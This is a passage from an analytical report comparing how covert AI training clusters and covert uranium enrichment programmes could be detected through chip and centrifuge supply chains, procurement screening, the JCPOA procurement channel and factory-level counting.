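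That share has since fallen. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold growth in 2023. They mention some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

Two calculations give similar figures for the stock at the end of 2026:

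- Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* shows Nvidia shipping 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total for five makers. The total was therefore about 4.5 million. If quarterly sales then grew at 2.5 times a year, the four quarters of 2026 would add about 33 million, for a stock of 53 million.
- Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. Applied to the 20 million, that gives 52 million.

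Both are based on estimates that could be off by half or more, and both include retired chips. If the stock is about 50 million, the example cluster would be about 0.06% of it. At the estimated sales rate for the third quarter of 2026, the industry shipped as much computing as the cluster contains about every seven hours.

The example cluster is a larger share of a single country's chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips its companies rent abroad, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The cluster is about 1% of the central estimate, and the range is wide enough that a hundred such clusters could go unnoticed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates how many chips were smuggled to China through 2025, and even the low end of its estimate, 290,000 H100-equivalents, would be enough for ten such clusters.

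How hard a programme is to detect depends on more than its share of world capacity. The world has more than 400 power reactors. If each needs ten times as much enrichment a year as a weapon does, a plant making one weapon's worth of uranium a year would do only about 0.025% as much enrichment as the civil industry, a smaller share than the chip cluster's. But enrichment companies mostly keep their centrifuges in their own plants, unlike chip companies, which sell chips by the million. A secret enrichment programme therefore has to look for parts, because very few finished centrifuges are for sale.

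### Why the AI threshold moves

The separative work needed to make weapon-grade uranium depends on the concentrations of uranium-235 in the starting material, the product and the waste. Engineers can choose those concentrations, and weapon designs differ in how much uranium they need, so Albright and colleagues warn that actual values can vary substantially from their round figures. But no invention changes the separative work needed to make a given amount of uranium at given concentrations, so a plant that could make enough for a weapon in 1990 could do so today.

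More capable centrifuges would reduce the number needed. A European centrifuge of the 1980s delivered about 30 SWU a year, so fewer than 170 would meet the 5,000-SWU target. The same survey lists a generic American machine at 350 SWU, so 15 would be enough. States that start from scratch have not come close to that output. Most of their first plants used machines of 1 to 5 SWU, and in 2013 Albright and colleagues thought such states were unlikely to get far beyond 30 or 40 SWU within a decade.

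Researchers also keep finding ways to train AI models to the same level of ability with less computation. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI, estimates that these improvements halve the computation needed every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. At the central rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years. The cluster would shrink from 29,000 H100s to about 3,600, or to about 1,400 B200s.

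If the required computation halves every five months, about 1,000 H100s would be enough after two years. If it halves every 14 months, about 8,800 would be needed. An agreement that relied on detecting clusters of 5,000 chips would fail in the first case but might still work in the second.

Growth in the chip supply adds to the effect. If the stock of chips grows about 2.5-fold in a year while the computation needed falls by almost two-thirds, the share of the world's computing that a covert run needs falls about sevenfold, from 0.14% to 0.02% in the example.

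A limit written as a fixed number of operations would therefore permit more capable models every year. If the parties lowered the limit to keep up, they would have to look for smaller clusters, which require fewer purchases. They could also try to slow research into better training methods, but that research wouldn't show up in customs records.

All of this assumes that a certain level of ability is dangerous in absolute terms. If a covert project mattered only because it might overtake its rivals, its needs would grow with theirs, and the example cluster would already be much too small to compete with the leading developers. An agreement that stopped those developers from building larger models would lower the size a covert project had to reach.

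### Taking longer or using more sites

A programme can use fewer machines if it has more time. For centrifuges the trade-off is simple, since half as many machines produce the same amount of enriched uranium in twice the time. The uranium can be stored as it accumulates, so the main drawbacks of a slow plant are that outsiders have longer to find it and its operator has to keep buying spares.

In theory, a covert programme could also use fewer chips by running them for longer. A run that takes 29,000 H100s 100 days would take about 14,500 of them 200 days, or about 7,900 a full year. With 1,000 H100s, it would take nearly eight years.

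But nobody would sensibly start an eight-year run while training methods were improving this fast. If the computation required fell by half every eight months, the owner of 1,000 H100s could wait two years, until the job was an eighth of its original size, and then finish it in one more year, for a total of three years instead of eight. At that rate of progress, any run that would take longer than about eleven and a half months finishes sooner if it starts later with better methods. A small cluster hidden today could therefore become important without its owner buying more chips, if the owner can learn about the new methods.

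Using several sites, by contrast, increases the number of chips needed. The sites have to exchange results during training, and chips that wait for data do less work. If splitting the run lowered utilisation from 40% to 30%, the run would need about 38,600 H100s instead of 29,000, or eight sites of 5,000. At 20%, it would need about 58,000, or twelve such sites.

How much utilisation falls depends on the links between sites and on the training method. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in data centres abroad, but doubts that they could use them for large-scale training because of delays in sending data. A reader replied that distance from China should not prevent training in a foreign data centre, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably a bigger barrier. The reader has a point when a single foreign site does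 all the training, since the chips exchange data with each other and not with the customer. Delays matter much more when distant sites train one model together.

Splitting the work across several sites makes each one easier to hide. OpenAI's computing drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, or roughly 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a cluster of 29,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 32 megawatts, while a site with 5,000 would draw 5 to 6 megawatts. The programme would still have to obtain at least as many chips in total, and probably more.

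## Civil demand and false alarms

Almost everyone who asks for the price of a vacuum pump has an honest use for it. In *Detecting the Barrage Approach to Illicit Procurement*, Albright, Brannan and Scheel (2009) put illicit enquiries at less than 0.1% of those received by one large European vacuum manufacturer. Statisticians use the term base rate for the proportion of purchases or enquiries that are illicit, before considering the evidence about a particular one. When the base rate is this low, most of the customers flagged by even a good screening method will be honest.

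### How honest enquiries hide illicit ones

Suppose, for illustration, that a manufacturer receives 100,000 enquiries, of which 100 are illicit, and uses a screen that catches 90% of the illicit enquiries and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. The screen would flag 90 illicit enquiries and 999 honest ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

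Here b is the base rate, c is the share of illicit enquiries that the screen catches, and f is the share of honest ones that it wrongly flags. Catching every illicit enquiry would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 8% to 9%. Cutting wrong flags from 1% to 0.1% of honest enquiries would raise it to 47%. "Less than a tenth of one percent" is an upper limit, so the true base rate could be much lower. With 10 illicit enquiries in 100,000 instead of 100, fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct.

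A second sign helps far more than a slightly better screen. Suppose staff check the flagged enquiries for a sign that appears in half of illicit enquiries and 1% of honest ones. That leaves 45 illicit enquiries and about 10 honest ones, so about 82% of the remaining flags are right. But staff who insist on both signs will miss 55 of the original 100 illicit enquiries instead of 10.

This is why watch lists flag combinations of goods. But a combination is stronger evidence only if the signs are independent. A food-packing company that orders vacuum pumps will probably want valves and gauges too, so an order for all three is hardly more suspicious than an order for one. An order for pumps is more suspicious if the company has also asked for high-strength carbon fibre.

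The second sign can also be the buyer's behaviour. The suspicious enquiries the manufacturer received were often for goods not on any control list. Its export control office, which collected enquiries from all the sales offices, therefore looked at who was asking, whether they named an end user and how often they repeated the request. In October 2006 a suspected Pakistani procurement agent asked the German sales office for a set of pumps and repair kits. Two days later a company in Dubai sent the same office an identical request. The manufacturer refused the requests and notified the authorities because of the repetition together with the missing or doubtful end users. Repetition alone can be innocent, since rival traders sometimes seek quotes for the same honest customer.

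### The same calculation for AI chips

Smuggling is a much larger part of the trade in AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025, based on indictments and press investigations. That was roughly 3% of the world's AI computing capacity, and about as much as the AI company xAI had at the time.

If 3,000 of every 100,000 H100-equivalents are smuggled, the screen from the first example would flag 2,700 of them, along with 970 that were not. About 74% of the flagged units would be smuggled. The table shows the same calculation for other base rates, using a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

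| What the screen is looking for | Base rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit enquiries to the vacuum manufacturer | 0.1% | 8% |
| Chips smuggled to China, low estimate (290,000) | 1.5% | 58% |
| Chips smuggled to China, central estimate (660,000) | 3% | 74% |
| Chips smuggled to China, high estimate (1.6 million) | 8% | 89% |
| One covert cluster of 29,000 H100s | 0.15% | 12% |

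The screen is the same in every row, so the results for smuggled chips are better only because smuggling is common. They don't show whether chips are easier to screen than pumps.

The base rates also have different denominators. The manufacturer's figure is a share of enquiries, most of which never lead to a sale. A smuggler who wants one set of pumps but sends the same request to five sales offices adds five illicit enquiries to the count. The chip figure is a share of computing capacity, so an order for 10,000 chips counts a hundred times as much as an order for 100. If smugglers place smaller orders than the big technology companies, their share of orders could be well above 3%. The two rates therefore cannot be used to work out how much more common smuggling is in one trade than in the other.

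Even a correct flag on a smuggled chip shows only that somebody diverted it from a declared buyer or use to a forbidden one, and an AI agreement might well permit the chip's actual use. In the last row of the table, which is closer to the problem inspectors would face under an agreement, the share of correct flags falls almost to the level for vacuum pumps. That share would be about 5% by the end of 2026, with a stock of perhaps 50 million H100-equivalents.

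### Who the honest buyers are

Maraging steel has the smallest civil market of the main centrifuge goods. Its buyers include aerospace firms, toolmakers and makers of competition fencing blades. International customs codes do not separate it from other alloy steels, so trade statistics do not show how much legitimate buyers take, and an investigator usually has to ask the steel mills.

The carbon fibre market is far larger, at well over 100,000 tonnes a year. Much of the fibre goes into wind-turbine blades, aircraft, gas tanks and sports equipment. A centrifuge programme would need a tiny fraction of that, but in strong grades that fewer civil buyers use.

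Vacuum equipment is a still bigger business. Atlas Copco, the Swedish group that owns the vacuum companies Edwards and Leybold, sold nearly 40 billion kronor of it in 2024, or a little under $4 billion. Its largest customers are chipmakers, which use vacuum pumps in many production steps. The AI boom therefore adds to the legitimate orders that can hide a centrifuge programme's purchases.

The AI chip market is much larger than any of these. Nvidia alone took in $115.8 billion in one recent quarter, mostly from data-centre products. But a few buyers dominate the market. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The rest belonged to AI developers, smaller cloud companies, governments, universities and Chinese technology companies, among others.

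That concentration makes screening easier. If investigators could rule out diversion by the five largest owners, they would have about 5.8 million H100-equivalents left to examine instead of 20 million. The same 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would make up about 11% of this smaller group, and 92% of the screen's flags would be correct. This assumes the five owners do not resell chips or let a covert project use them. A vacuum manufacturer cannot narrow its search in this way, because no small group of customers sends most of its honest enquiries.

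### The cost of refusing a sale

A seller is more willing to act on a doubtful flag when losing the sale would cost it little. The European manufacturer could ignore its Pakistani enquiries at almost no cost because they were a small part of its business. German firms were less careful in the 1980s, when they supplied the centrifuge programmes of Pakistan and Iraq. Germany tightened its export laws only after the resulting scandals.

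Chip companies have much more to lose from false alarms. If Nvidia held up 1% of its legitimate orders by value, it would delay more than $1 billion of sales a quarter. Most of these orders would presumably go ahead after a check, but delays matter to customers who are racing to build data centres.

Restrictions on a whole country cost even more. According to Epoch AI, China imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips between their introduction in 2024 and the US licensing requirement of April 2025. After the rule took effect, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, largely for H20 stock and purchase commitments. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure and told reporters that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. His claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of diverted chips, though the estimate came a year later and draws on cases that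 were not public when he spoke.

The US government then acquired a financial interest of its own. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 there, with the government taking 25%. Under these arrangements, an official who blocks a sale also gives up government income. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, and they may be right.

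Refusing lawful sales can also increase smuggling. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips reached China illicitly between April and July 2025, while the H20 restriction was in force. The base rate of violations depends partly on the rules, because a stricter rule makes some previously lawful purchases illegal and gives buyers who still want the goods a reason to turn to smugglers.

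### A channel for approved purchases

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), required prior approval for nearly every sale of listed nuclear or dual-use goods to Iran, whether for its permitted nuclear work or for ordinary industry. A sale outside this "procurement channel" was a violation even if the buyer was a genuine carmaker, so investigators who found one no longer had to prove what the goods were for.

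The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, which made the channel binding on all states for ten years. The Procurement Working Group of the Joint Commission's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017) describes how it worked:

1. A company that wanted to sell to Iran applied to its own government, which sent a proposal to the Security Council. The proposal named the exporter, the importer, the goods, their intended use and the place of use.
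2. An Iranian authority signed a certificate confirming the use. For nuclear goods this was the country's atomic energy organisation, and for other goods the industry ministry.
3. The working group, made up of China, France, Germany, Iran, Russia, Britain and the United States, with an EU coordinator, had 20 working days to make a recommendation, or 30 with an extension. Approval needed consensus.
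4. If the group recommended against a sale, two members could send the case to the deal's Joint Commission, which had another 10 working days.
5. The Security Council made the final decision within five working days.

The channel covered items on the two Nuclear Suppliers Group lists and any other item that the exporting state thought could contribute to a breach of the deal. It also covered related services, such as training and finance, and Iranian investment in certain nuclear businesses abroad. The exporting state had to secure a right to check how and where Iran used the goods.

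### How much trade went through it

The Security Council had received 52 proposals from five countries by December 2024, according to Frazier's *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (2024). Officials had expected many more. The Council approved 37 and rejected five, and the applicants withdrew the other ten. The average case took 50 calendar days. The working group had met 99 times by May 2025 (JCPOA Joint Commission, *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council*, 2025), or nearly twice for every proposal.

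The declared uses in the early proposals were ordinary. *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* (Albright and Stricker, 2016, later updated) counted 16 proposals by mid-2017. The goods included machine tools, frequency changers, capacitors and carbon fibre. Six proposals named Iran's car industry as the user, and others named makers of medicines, cement and aluminium cans. Iran had used some of the same industries as cover for illicit purchases, so the working group still had to tell genuine applications from false ones.

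Few exporters used the channel, partly because banks would not finance the sales. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)* adds that many companies may not have known about the requirement. Iranian buyers had also spent decades building networks to evade sanctions and had not given them up. The low caseload was therefore not evidence that Iran was buying few listed goods.

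Some goods did go around the channel. The United Arab Emirates told the UN that between May 2016 and December 2017 it had seized four shipments of dual-use items bound for Iran, including tungsten parts and ten capacitors. The United States reported that Iran had obtained carbon fibre and aluminium alloys without approval. The Washington Institute later noted that the UN Secretariat never determined whether those goods, including fifty tons of the alloys, met the specifications on the control lists. Investigators still had to establish this, even though the channel had spared them from arguing about the goods' purpose.

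### Where the channel was weak

Albright and Stricker thought the reviews were too hurried. National agencies often had one to five days to investigate a buyer, and a government that did not object in time in effect consented. As of mid-2017, Albright and Stricker knew of no case of an exporting state going to Iran to check how a buyer was using the goods. For dual-use items, the deal gave only the supplying country the right to make such a check.

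Some of the most sensitive work was exempt. Suppliers to the conversion of the underground Fordow enrichment plant and the redesign of the Arak reactor only had to notify the Security Council ten days in advance. Russia and China, which were doing much of that work, had pressed for this. Albright and Stricker considered the exemptions a dangerous precedent, though both projects were meant to make the sites less useful for weapons.

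The exporting state was responsible for seeking approval. Iran had insisted on this during the negotiations, and in 2018 it suggested that the UN should do more to inform governments of the requirement. The Washington Institute called the suggestion brazen, because Iran could have refused any listed goods that arrived without approval.

The channel also depended on the political deal behind it, which the United States left in May 2018, and the United States withdrew from the working group too. Companies that used the channel then risked renewed US sanctions, even with UN approval. Of the 52 proposals, 37 had already arrived by June 2018.

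### After UN sanctions returned

In August 2025 France, Germany and Britain formally accused Iran of failing to keep its commitments. This started a 30-day countdown, after which the earlier UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. No permanent member could veto this "snapback", because a veto would only block the resolution that kept the sanctions lifted. The Council adopted no such resolution, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. They include trade restrictions on goods with nuclear uses and allow governments to seize banned shipments (Nichols, *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*, 2025). The EU also restored its own ban on exporting dual-use and nuclear goods to Iran (Covington, *Reimposition of UN-Mandated Sanctions Against Iran and Additional EU and UK Sanctions*, 2025).

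China, Russia and Iran say that the snapback was invalid and that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. Either way, the channel has ended. The Security Council facilitator's mandate ended on that date, and the UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) records no new proposals in the channel's last months.

The sanctions system was restored automatically, including its independent panel of experts to report violations, but the Council had to appoint the panel's members by consensus and never did. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). Two weeks later the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*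 (Massoud, 2026).

### What a channel for AI chips would require

A channel for chips would be harder to run than Iran's in almost every way, but disputes like the one over the aluminium alloys should be rare. An inspector can usually tell from a chip's model number whether it is above a performance limit.

The channel for Iran controlled exports to one country. Most AI chips end up in the United States, where many of the largest designers and buyers are, so a channel that covered only exports would miss most of the trade. An agreement between equals would also have to cover domestic sales, including sales of Chinese chips to Chinese companies. It would have to address rented computing too, since current US rules generally let Chinese customers rent chips in foreign data centres.

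Reviewing each sale would be impossible. In the last quarter of 2025 alone, chip companies sold computing capacity equal to about 25,000 racks of Nvidia's B200 chips. The Iranian channel, by comparison, handled 52 proposals in nine years. A workable system would probably approve buyers instead of individual sales. The largest owners could receive general permits in return for declaring the chips they hold and accepting inspections, so reviewers could concentrate on new companies, resellers and unusual orders.

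Approval would also have to be quick. An average wait of 50 days is half the length of the 100-day training run in the earlier example, and long delays give buyers a reason to buy elsewhere. Banks, insurers and shippers would need a guarantee that no party would punish them for handling an approved sale.

The decision rule may be the hardest part to negotiate. Under the Iranian system, a single member of the working group could object to a sale. If the United States and China had that power over each other's data centres, each could use it to hold back a commercial rival. They could instead agree on limits in advance, automatically approve any declared purchase within them, and review only the exceptions individually. The agreement should also forbid buyers from accepting unapproved chips, so that a government could not blame the seller, as Iran did.

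Honest mistakes would still produce false alarms. A small cloud company might buy second-hand servers without knowing that it needed approval, and its purchase would look much like the first delivery to a covert cluster. Inspectors would have to visit some of these companies to tell the two apart, which they could do only if the agreement gave them access.

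## How many companies can supply the goods

When only a few companies make a product, governments can warn all of them, and a buyer turned away by one has few others to try. Far fewer companies make AI chips than make most centrifuge goods, but the chips then pass to a great many sellers and owners.

### Centrifuge goods with few makers and with many

Relatively few companies make high-grade maraging steel, strong carbon fibre and accurate pressure gauges. In 2013 Albright and colleagues listed the steel and the fibre among goods that companies in developing countries could not always make. India was a partial exception, since its state-owned company Midhani already made maraging steel for the country's space rockets.

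A centrifuge plant built to Pakistan's design needs hundreds or thousands of pressure gauges. Accurate gauges are hard to make, so smugglers kept returning to the same American manufacturer, MKS. In the early 1980s the US government refused a licence for thousands of MKS gauges that Pakistan wanted. Pakistan then tried less direct routes, and many of those attempts succeeded.

A company's own sales staff can also get around its controls. In 2012 US prosecutors charged Qiang Hu, a sales manager at MKS's Shanghai subsidiary, with conspiring to sell thousands of gauges to unauthorised customers. They alleged that Hu and others had used two sham trading companies to obtain export licences for gauges worth more than $6.5 million. Hu later pleaded guilty. MKS appears to have cooperated fully, and prosecutors did not investigate the company itself.

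Many more companies make vacuum pumps, valves and machine tools, but a centrifuge programme will not readily accept all of their products. Chinese companies advertised suitable types of pump in 2013, but Albright and colleagues judged that the key ones were not good enough to attract foreign centrifuge programmes. In 2011, an Iranian front company used two intermediaries in China to seek Western-made equipment that Chinese manufacturers also produced. The second intermediary told the Western companies' local subsidiaries that the equipment would stay in China.

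When buyers prefer certain makers, investigators need to watch fewer suppliers closely. But buyers can switch if those makers stop selling, as Iran did when it turned to less corrosion-resistant pressure gauges.

### How the Khan network found new suppliers

The Khan network got around refusals by paying ordinary workshops to make centrifuge parts. Albright and Hinderstein (2006) report in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* that the network decided to fill Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges outside Pakistan. It looked for countries with capable industry but weak export laws or little knowledge of nuclear technology. Many of the workshops did not know what they were making and had little reason to question the cover stories.

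One supplier to A.Q. Khan's network was a factory near Kuala Lumpur owned by Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company. B.S.A. Tahir, Khan's business partner, arranged the order, and a Swiss engineer from the network worked at the factory as a consultant. Malaysian police reported in 2004 that the factory had made 14 types of centrifuge part. The company's owners said they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

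Malaysia did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but Turkey and South Africa did, and workshops in both countries also supplied the network. Membership did not guarantee control, and Albright and Hinderstein point out that it even helped these companies, because they could buy goods from other member countries with almost no checks on the final use.

The network also arranged for Libya to have its own workshop for making centrifuge parts. Most of the workshop's machine tools and furnaces came from Europe, particularly from or through Spain and Italy. Some were not on the dual-use list, but they were good enough to make the parts because the network also supplied detailed manufacturing instructions. A programme that has such instructions can buy from many more companies.

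The United States and Britain found the Malaysian parts in October 2003, when they had the ship *BBC China* diverted to Italy. They missed many Turkish-made parts on the same ship. By the time Libya gave up its programme that December, it had received a large number of components from this order but no maraging steel rotor tubes or bellows, which were among the hardest parts to make. That fits the idea that progress is slower when few companies can make a part, although the network might have delivered them with more time.

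### Whether suppliers have multiplied since 2013

Albright and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Science and International Security, expected the number of high-technology suppliers to grow over the next five to ten years. They were most worried about China, where Western companies were selling manufacturing technology to Chinese firms and training Chinese engineers in their factories there. Chinese officials said the country had about 500,000 private companies, many of which knew little or nothing about export controls. Albright's group forecast that these companies would learn to make vacuum equipment, carbon fibre and machine tools good enough for a centrifuge plant.

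For carbon fibre, the forecast looks broadly right. China now has more production capacity than any other country, and its companies sell several high-strength grades. Export Compliance Daily's *US Sanctions People, Companies Involved in Iran-China Carbon Fiber Trade* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the United States sanctioned three executives of Shanghai Tanchain New Material Technology, which had shipped carbon fibre to Iran. In a statement in Iran Watch's *Imposing Sanctions on China- and Iran-based Entities and Individuals*, the US government accuses the suppliers of also helping Iran get raw materials and machines for making its own fibre. But it says the supplies were for ballistic missiles, so the case does not show that the fibre was good enough for centrifuge rotors.

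Evidence about centrifuge goods is more limited. King's College London's *US designates new Iran centrifuge material supply networks* describes US sanctions on several Chinese entities for allegedly supplying Iran's centrifuge company, apparently after the 2015 nuclear deal. One route used a front company in Belgium. However, a Chinese seller may not be the manufacturer. In 2013, many of the goods Iran bought through China came from Europe, the United States or Japan.

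Some industries have also become more concentrated. Atlas Copco bought the vacuum company Edwards in 2014 and its rival Leybold in 2016, so a single export control office could now see enquiries that once went to competitors. The other countries on the 2013 list of future suppliers, which included Brazil, India and Turkey, are harder to assess because sanctions notices cover only the companies that governments catch and decide to name.

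### Who makes AI chips

AI chip production has few suppliers at every stage, and one company dominates two of the four stages in the table.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei | 66%, 22%, 5%, 5% and 3% of the computing capacity these five shipped in late 2025 |
| Processor manufacture | TSMC | About 90% of the world's most advanced production |
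| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Packages chips for the four largest US designers |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 |

The design shares come from shipment figures in Voronoi's ranking, and the manufacturing share is an estimate by Epoch AI. Nvidia's lead is smaller by number of chips, since it had sold only about half of all AI chips by late 2025. Google relies on Broadcom to help turn its designs into finished chips. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents for Google in the third quarter of 2026, about twice Google's total for the last quarter of 2025. But the whole market had probably doubled too, to about 9 million, which would leave Google's share at about 22%.

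More companies are now designing their own AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* reports that every major cloud company does so, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first chip. These new designers have barely increased the number of factories to watch, because TSMC makes almost all of their chips.

Suppliers' shares of the memory market can change quickly even when no new suppliers enter. SK Hynix fell from 64% to 50% of high-bandwidth memory revenue in the year to mid-2026, while Samsung rose from 15% to 33%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The same three companies still made practically all high-bandwidth memory, though Chinese manufacturers are trying to join them.

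### From a few factories to many owners

More companies become involved once the chips leave the packaging plant. Nvidia and AMD, which shipped about 70% of the computing capacity in late 2025, mainly sell to other companies, while Google and Amazon have put most of their own chips into their own data centres.

The AI chips first go to server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro. Some servers go straight to the largest cloud companies. Others pass through distributors and resellers to universities, ordinary businesses and smaller cloud companies, which may rent the same chips to thousands of customers. Any of these companies could divert chips or rent them to a forbidden project.

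Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) attributes about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to its four or five largest customers. If that is still true, Nvidia's other data-centre customers now spend roughly $50 billion a quarter. Google has also started to supply its chips to outside customers such as the AI company Anthropic.

Many companies make centrifuge parts, but there are few lawful enrichment plants, so inspectors can count centrifuges where they operate. AI chips have few makers and many lawful users, so they are easiest to count at the factory.

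### Counting chips at the factory

Packaging and high-bandwidth memory are better places to count AI chips than TSMC's processor lines, which mostly make chips for phones, computers and network equipment. A typical chip goes into packaging about eight weeks before it ships, so counting at that stage would also give some early warning.

Inspectors could check memory makers' records against those of packaging plants. Nvidia's B300 chip uses eight stacks of memory. Suppose the memory makers reported delivering 8 million stacks for B300s, but the packaging plant reported making only 950,000 chips, which would use 7.6 million. Inspectors would have to find out whether the other 400,000 stacks were defective, in storage or inside 50,000 unreported chips.

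A count of parts that started only when an agreement took effect would miss those that buyers had already stockpiled. In December 2024, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers as new US controls were about to block such sales, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

Analysts can already estimate production without entering a factory. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, describes how the research firm Bernstein used South Korean export statistics to estimate Samsung's and SK Hynix's sales. The two companies prepare their memory in different regions, so Bernstein could match each region's exports to one company. It put Samsung's revenue from high-bandwidth memory at $8.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and SK Hynix's at $7.6 billion. Such figures measure revenue, not the number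 of memory stacks, and they leave out memory that stays in South Korea.

Outside estimates of chip sales are much too rough for finding one covert cluster. In most of Epoch AI's ranges, the upper end is about twice the lower end, while the example cluster of 29,000 H100s equals only about seven hours of sales. Inspectors would need to see the factories' own records and check them against individual chips.

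They would also have to agree on what counts as one chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* rates Nvidia's sales disclosures as the most informative in the industry, but even these can mislead. In October 2025 Nvidia said it had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but it was counting the two large pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so the total was about 3 million chips.

### Why suppliers might cooperate or refuse

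Export laws give suppliers a strong reason to cooperate, at least where governments enforce them. A large manufacturer also has a reputation to protect and can afford specialist staff to check orders. A small workshop may have neither, and a single centrifuge order could be a large part of its income. Albright and colleagues found that weak enforcement and the government's emphasis on exports encouraged companies in China to make such sales.

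Memory makers currently have another reason to be careful about their buyers. All three have sold nearly everything they can make, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Refusing a suspicious buyer therefore costs them very little, because they can sell the same memory to someone else. They would have less reason to refuse if supply caught up with demand.

Reporting on a major customer is much harder. By late 2025 Nvidia was using more than three-quarters of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. A memory maker would be reluctant to risk angering such a customer by giving records to inspectors, unless the law required all its competitors to hand over theirs too.

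Chip companies also treat their output, defect rates and customer lists as trade secrets. During the chip shortage of 2021, the US Commerce Department asked them for information about their inventories, orders and customers. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix replied but withheld details about individual customers. All three depend heavily on American customers and technology, so other governments could expect at least as much resistance. An agreement could let inspectors check totals without learning prices or technical details, but it would have to make disclosure compulsory.

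### Whether rivals would believe the count

China would have good reason to question a count that came only from Nvidia, TSMC and the three memory makers. Two of these companies are American, and the others are based in places that depend on the United States for their security. If they left out chips meant for a secret American project, China might have no independent way to notice. The United States would have similar doubts about figures from Huawei.

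Distrust of chip manufacturers already affects ordinary trade. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. A government that suspects a chip has hidden functions is unlikely to trust the manufacturer's production figures.

Inspectors from the United States and China could count the chips together, but the location of the factories makes this difficult. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, which China claims, so the two governments would probably argue over who had the authority to admit inspectors. South Korea's memory factories might be easier to start with, since the United States and China both have diplomatic relations with South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix together earn more than 80% of the world's revenue from high-bandwidth memory, but inspectors would still need access to Micron's factories elsewhere to count the rest.

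## Domestic production and chipmaking tools

When a state makes its own centrifuges or chips, supply-chain detection depends on what it still has to buy, such as the machines that shape rotors or print circuits. Experts have argued for more than a decade about how much a centrifuge programme must buy abroad. China's growing chip production raises a similar question about AI chips.

### The dispute over home-made centrifuges

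In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the US State Department, argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled goods. He reasons that the technology has not changed, while ordinary engineering has improved almost everywhere. Kemp says in MIT News' *3 Questions* that the research covered 21 centrifuge programmes and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He concluded from it that the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s.

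Sources differ on how many countries built enrichment plants alone. In the summary *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, puts the number at 13 of the 20 that built them. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) puts it at 14. Some government studies also support Kemp. A declassified American study, released by the National Security Archive (2022), sorted countries into three groups by technical skill and industrial activity, and judged a small centrifuge plant feasible for every country it described that had no weapons programme.

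Kemp's favourite example is Australia's centrifuge programme. In a 2025 lecture at MIT, he said that it never employed more than six people, none of whom had worked in a relevant field. They took about six years to develop a working centrifuge, while the average across the programmes in the lecture was about 24 months.

Kemp published an earlier version of this argument in 2012, and Albright and colleagues replied that fully domestic production has been historically rare. They expect a state with good engineers but no centrifuge designs to need about ten years to build its first plant, even with modern computers and machine tools. Detailed drawings and experienced specialists might cut that to seven. Sweden had money and excellent staff, but its programme ran from 1969 to 1979 without producing a working prototype. China dropped its own centrifuges in the 1990s and bought Russian ones.

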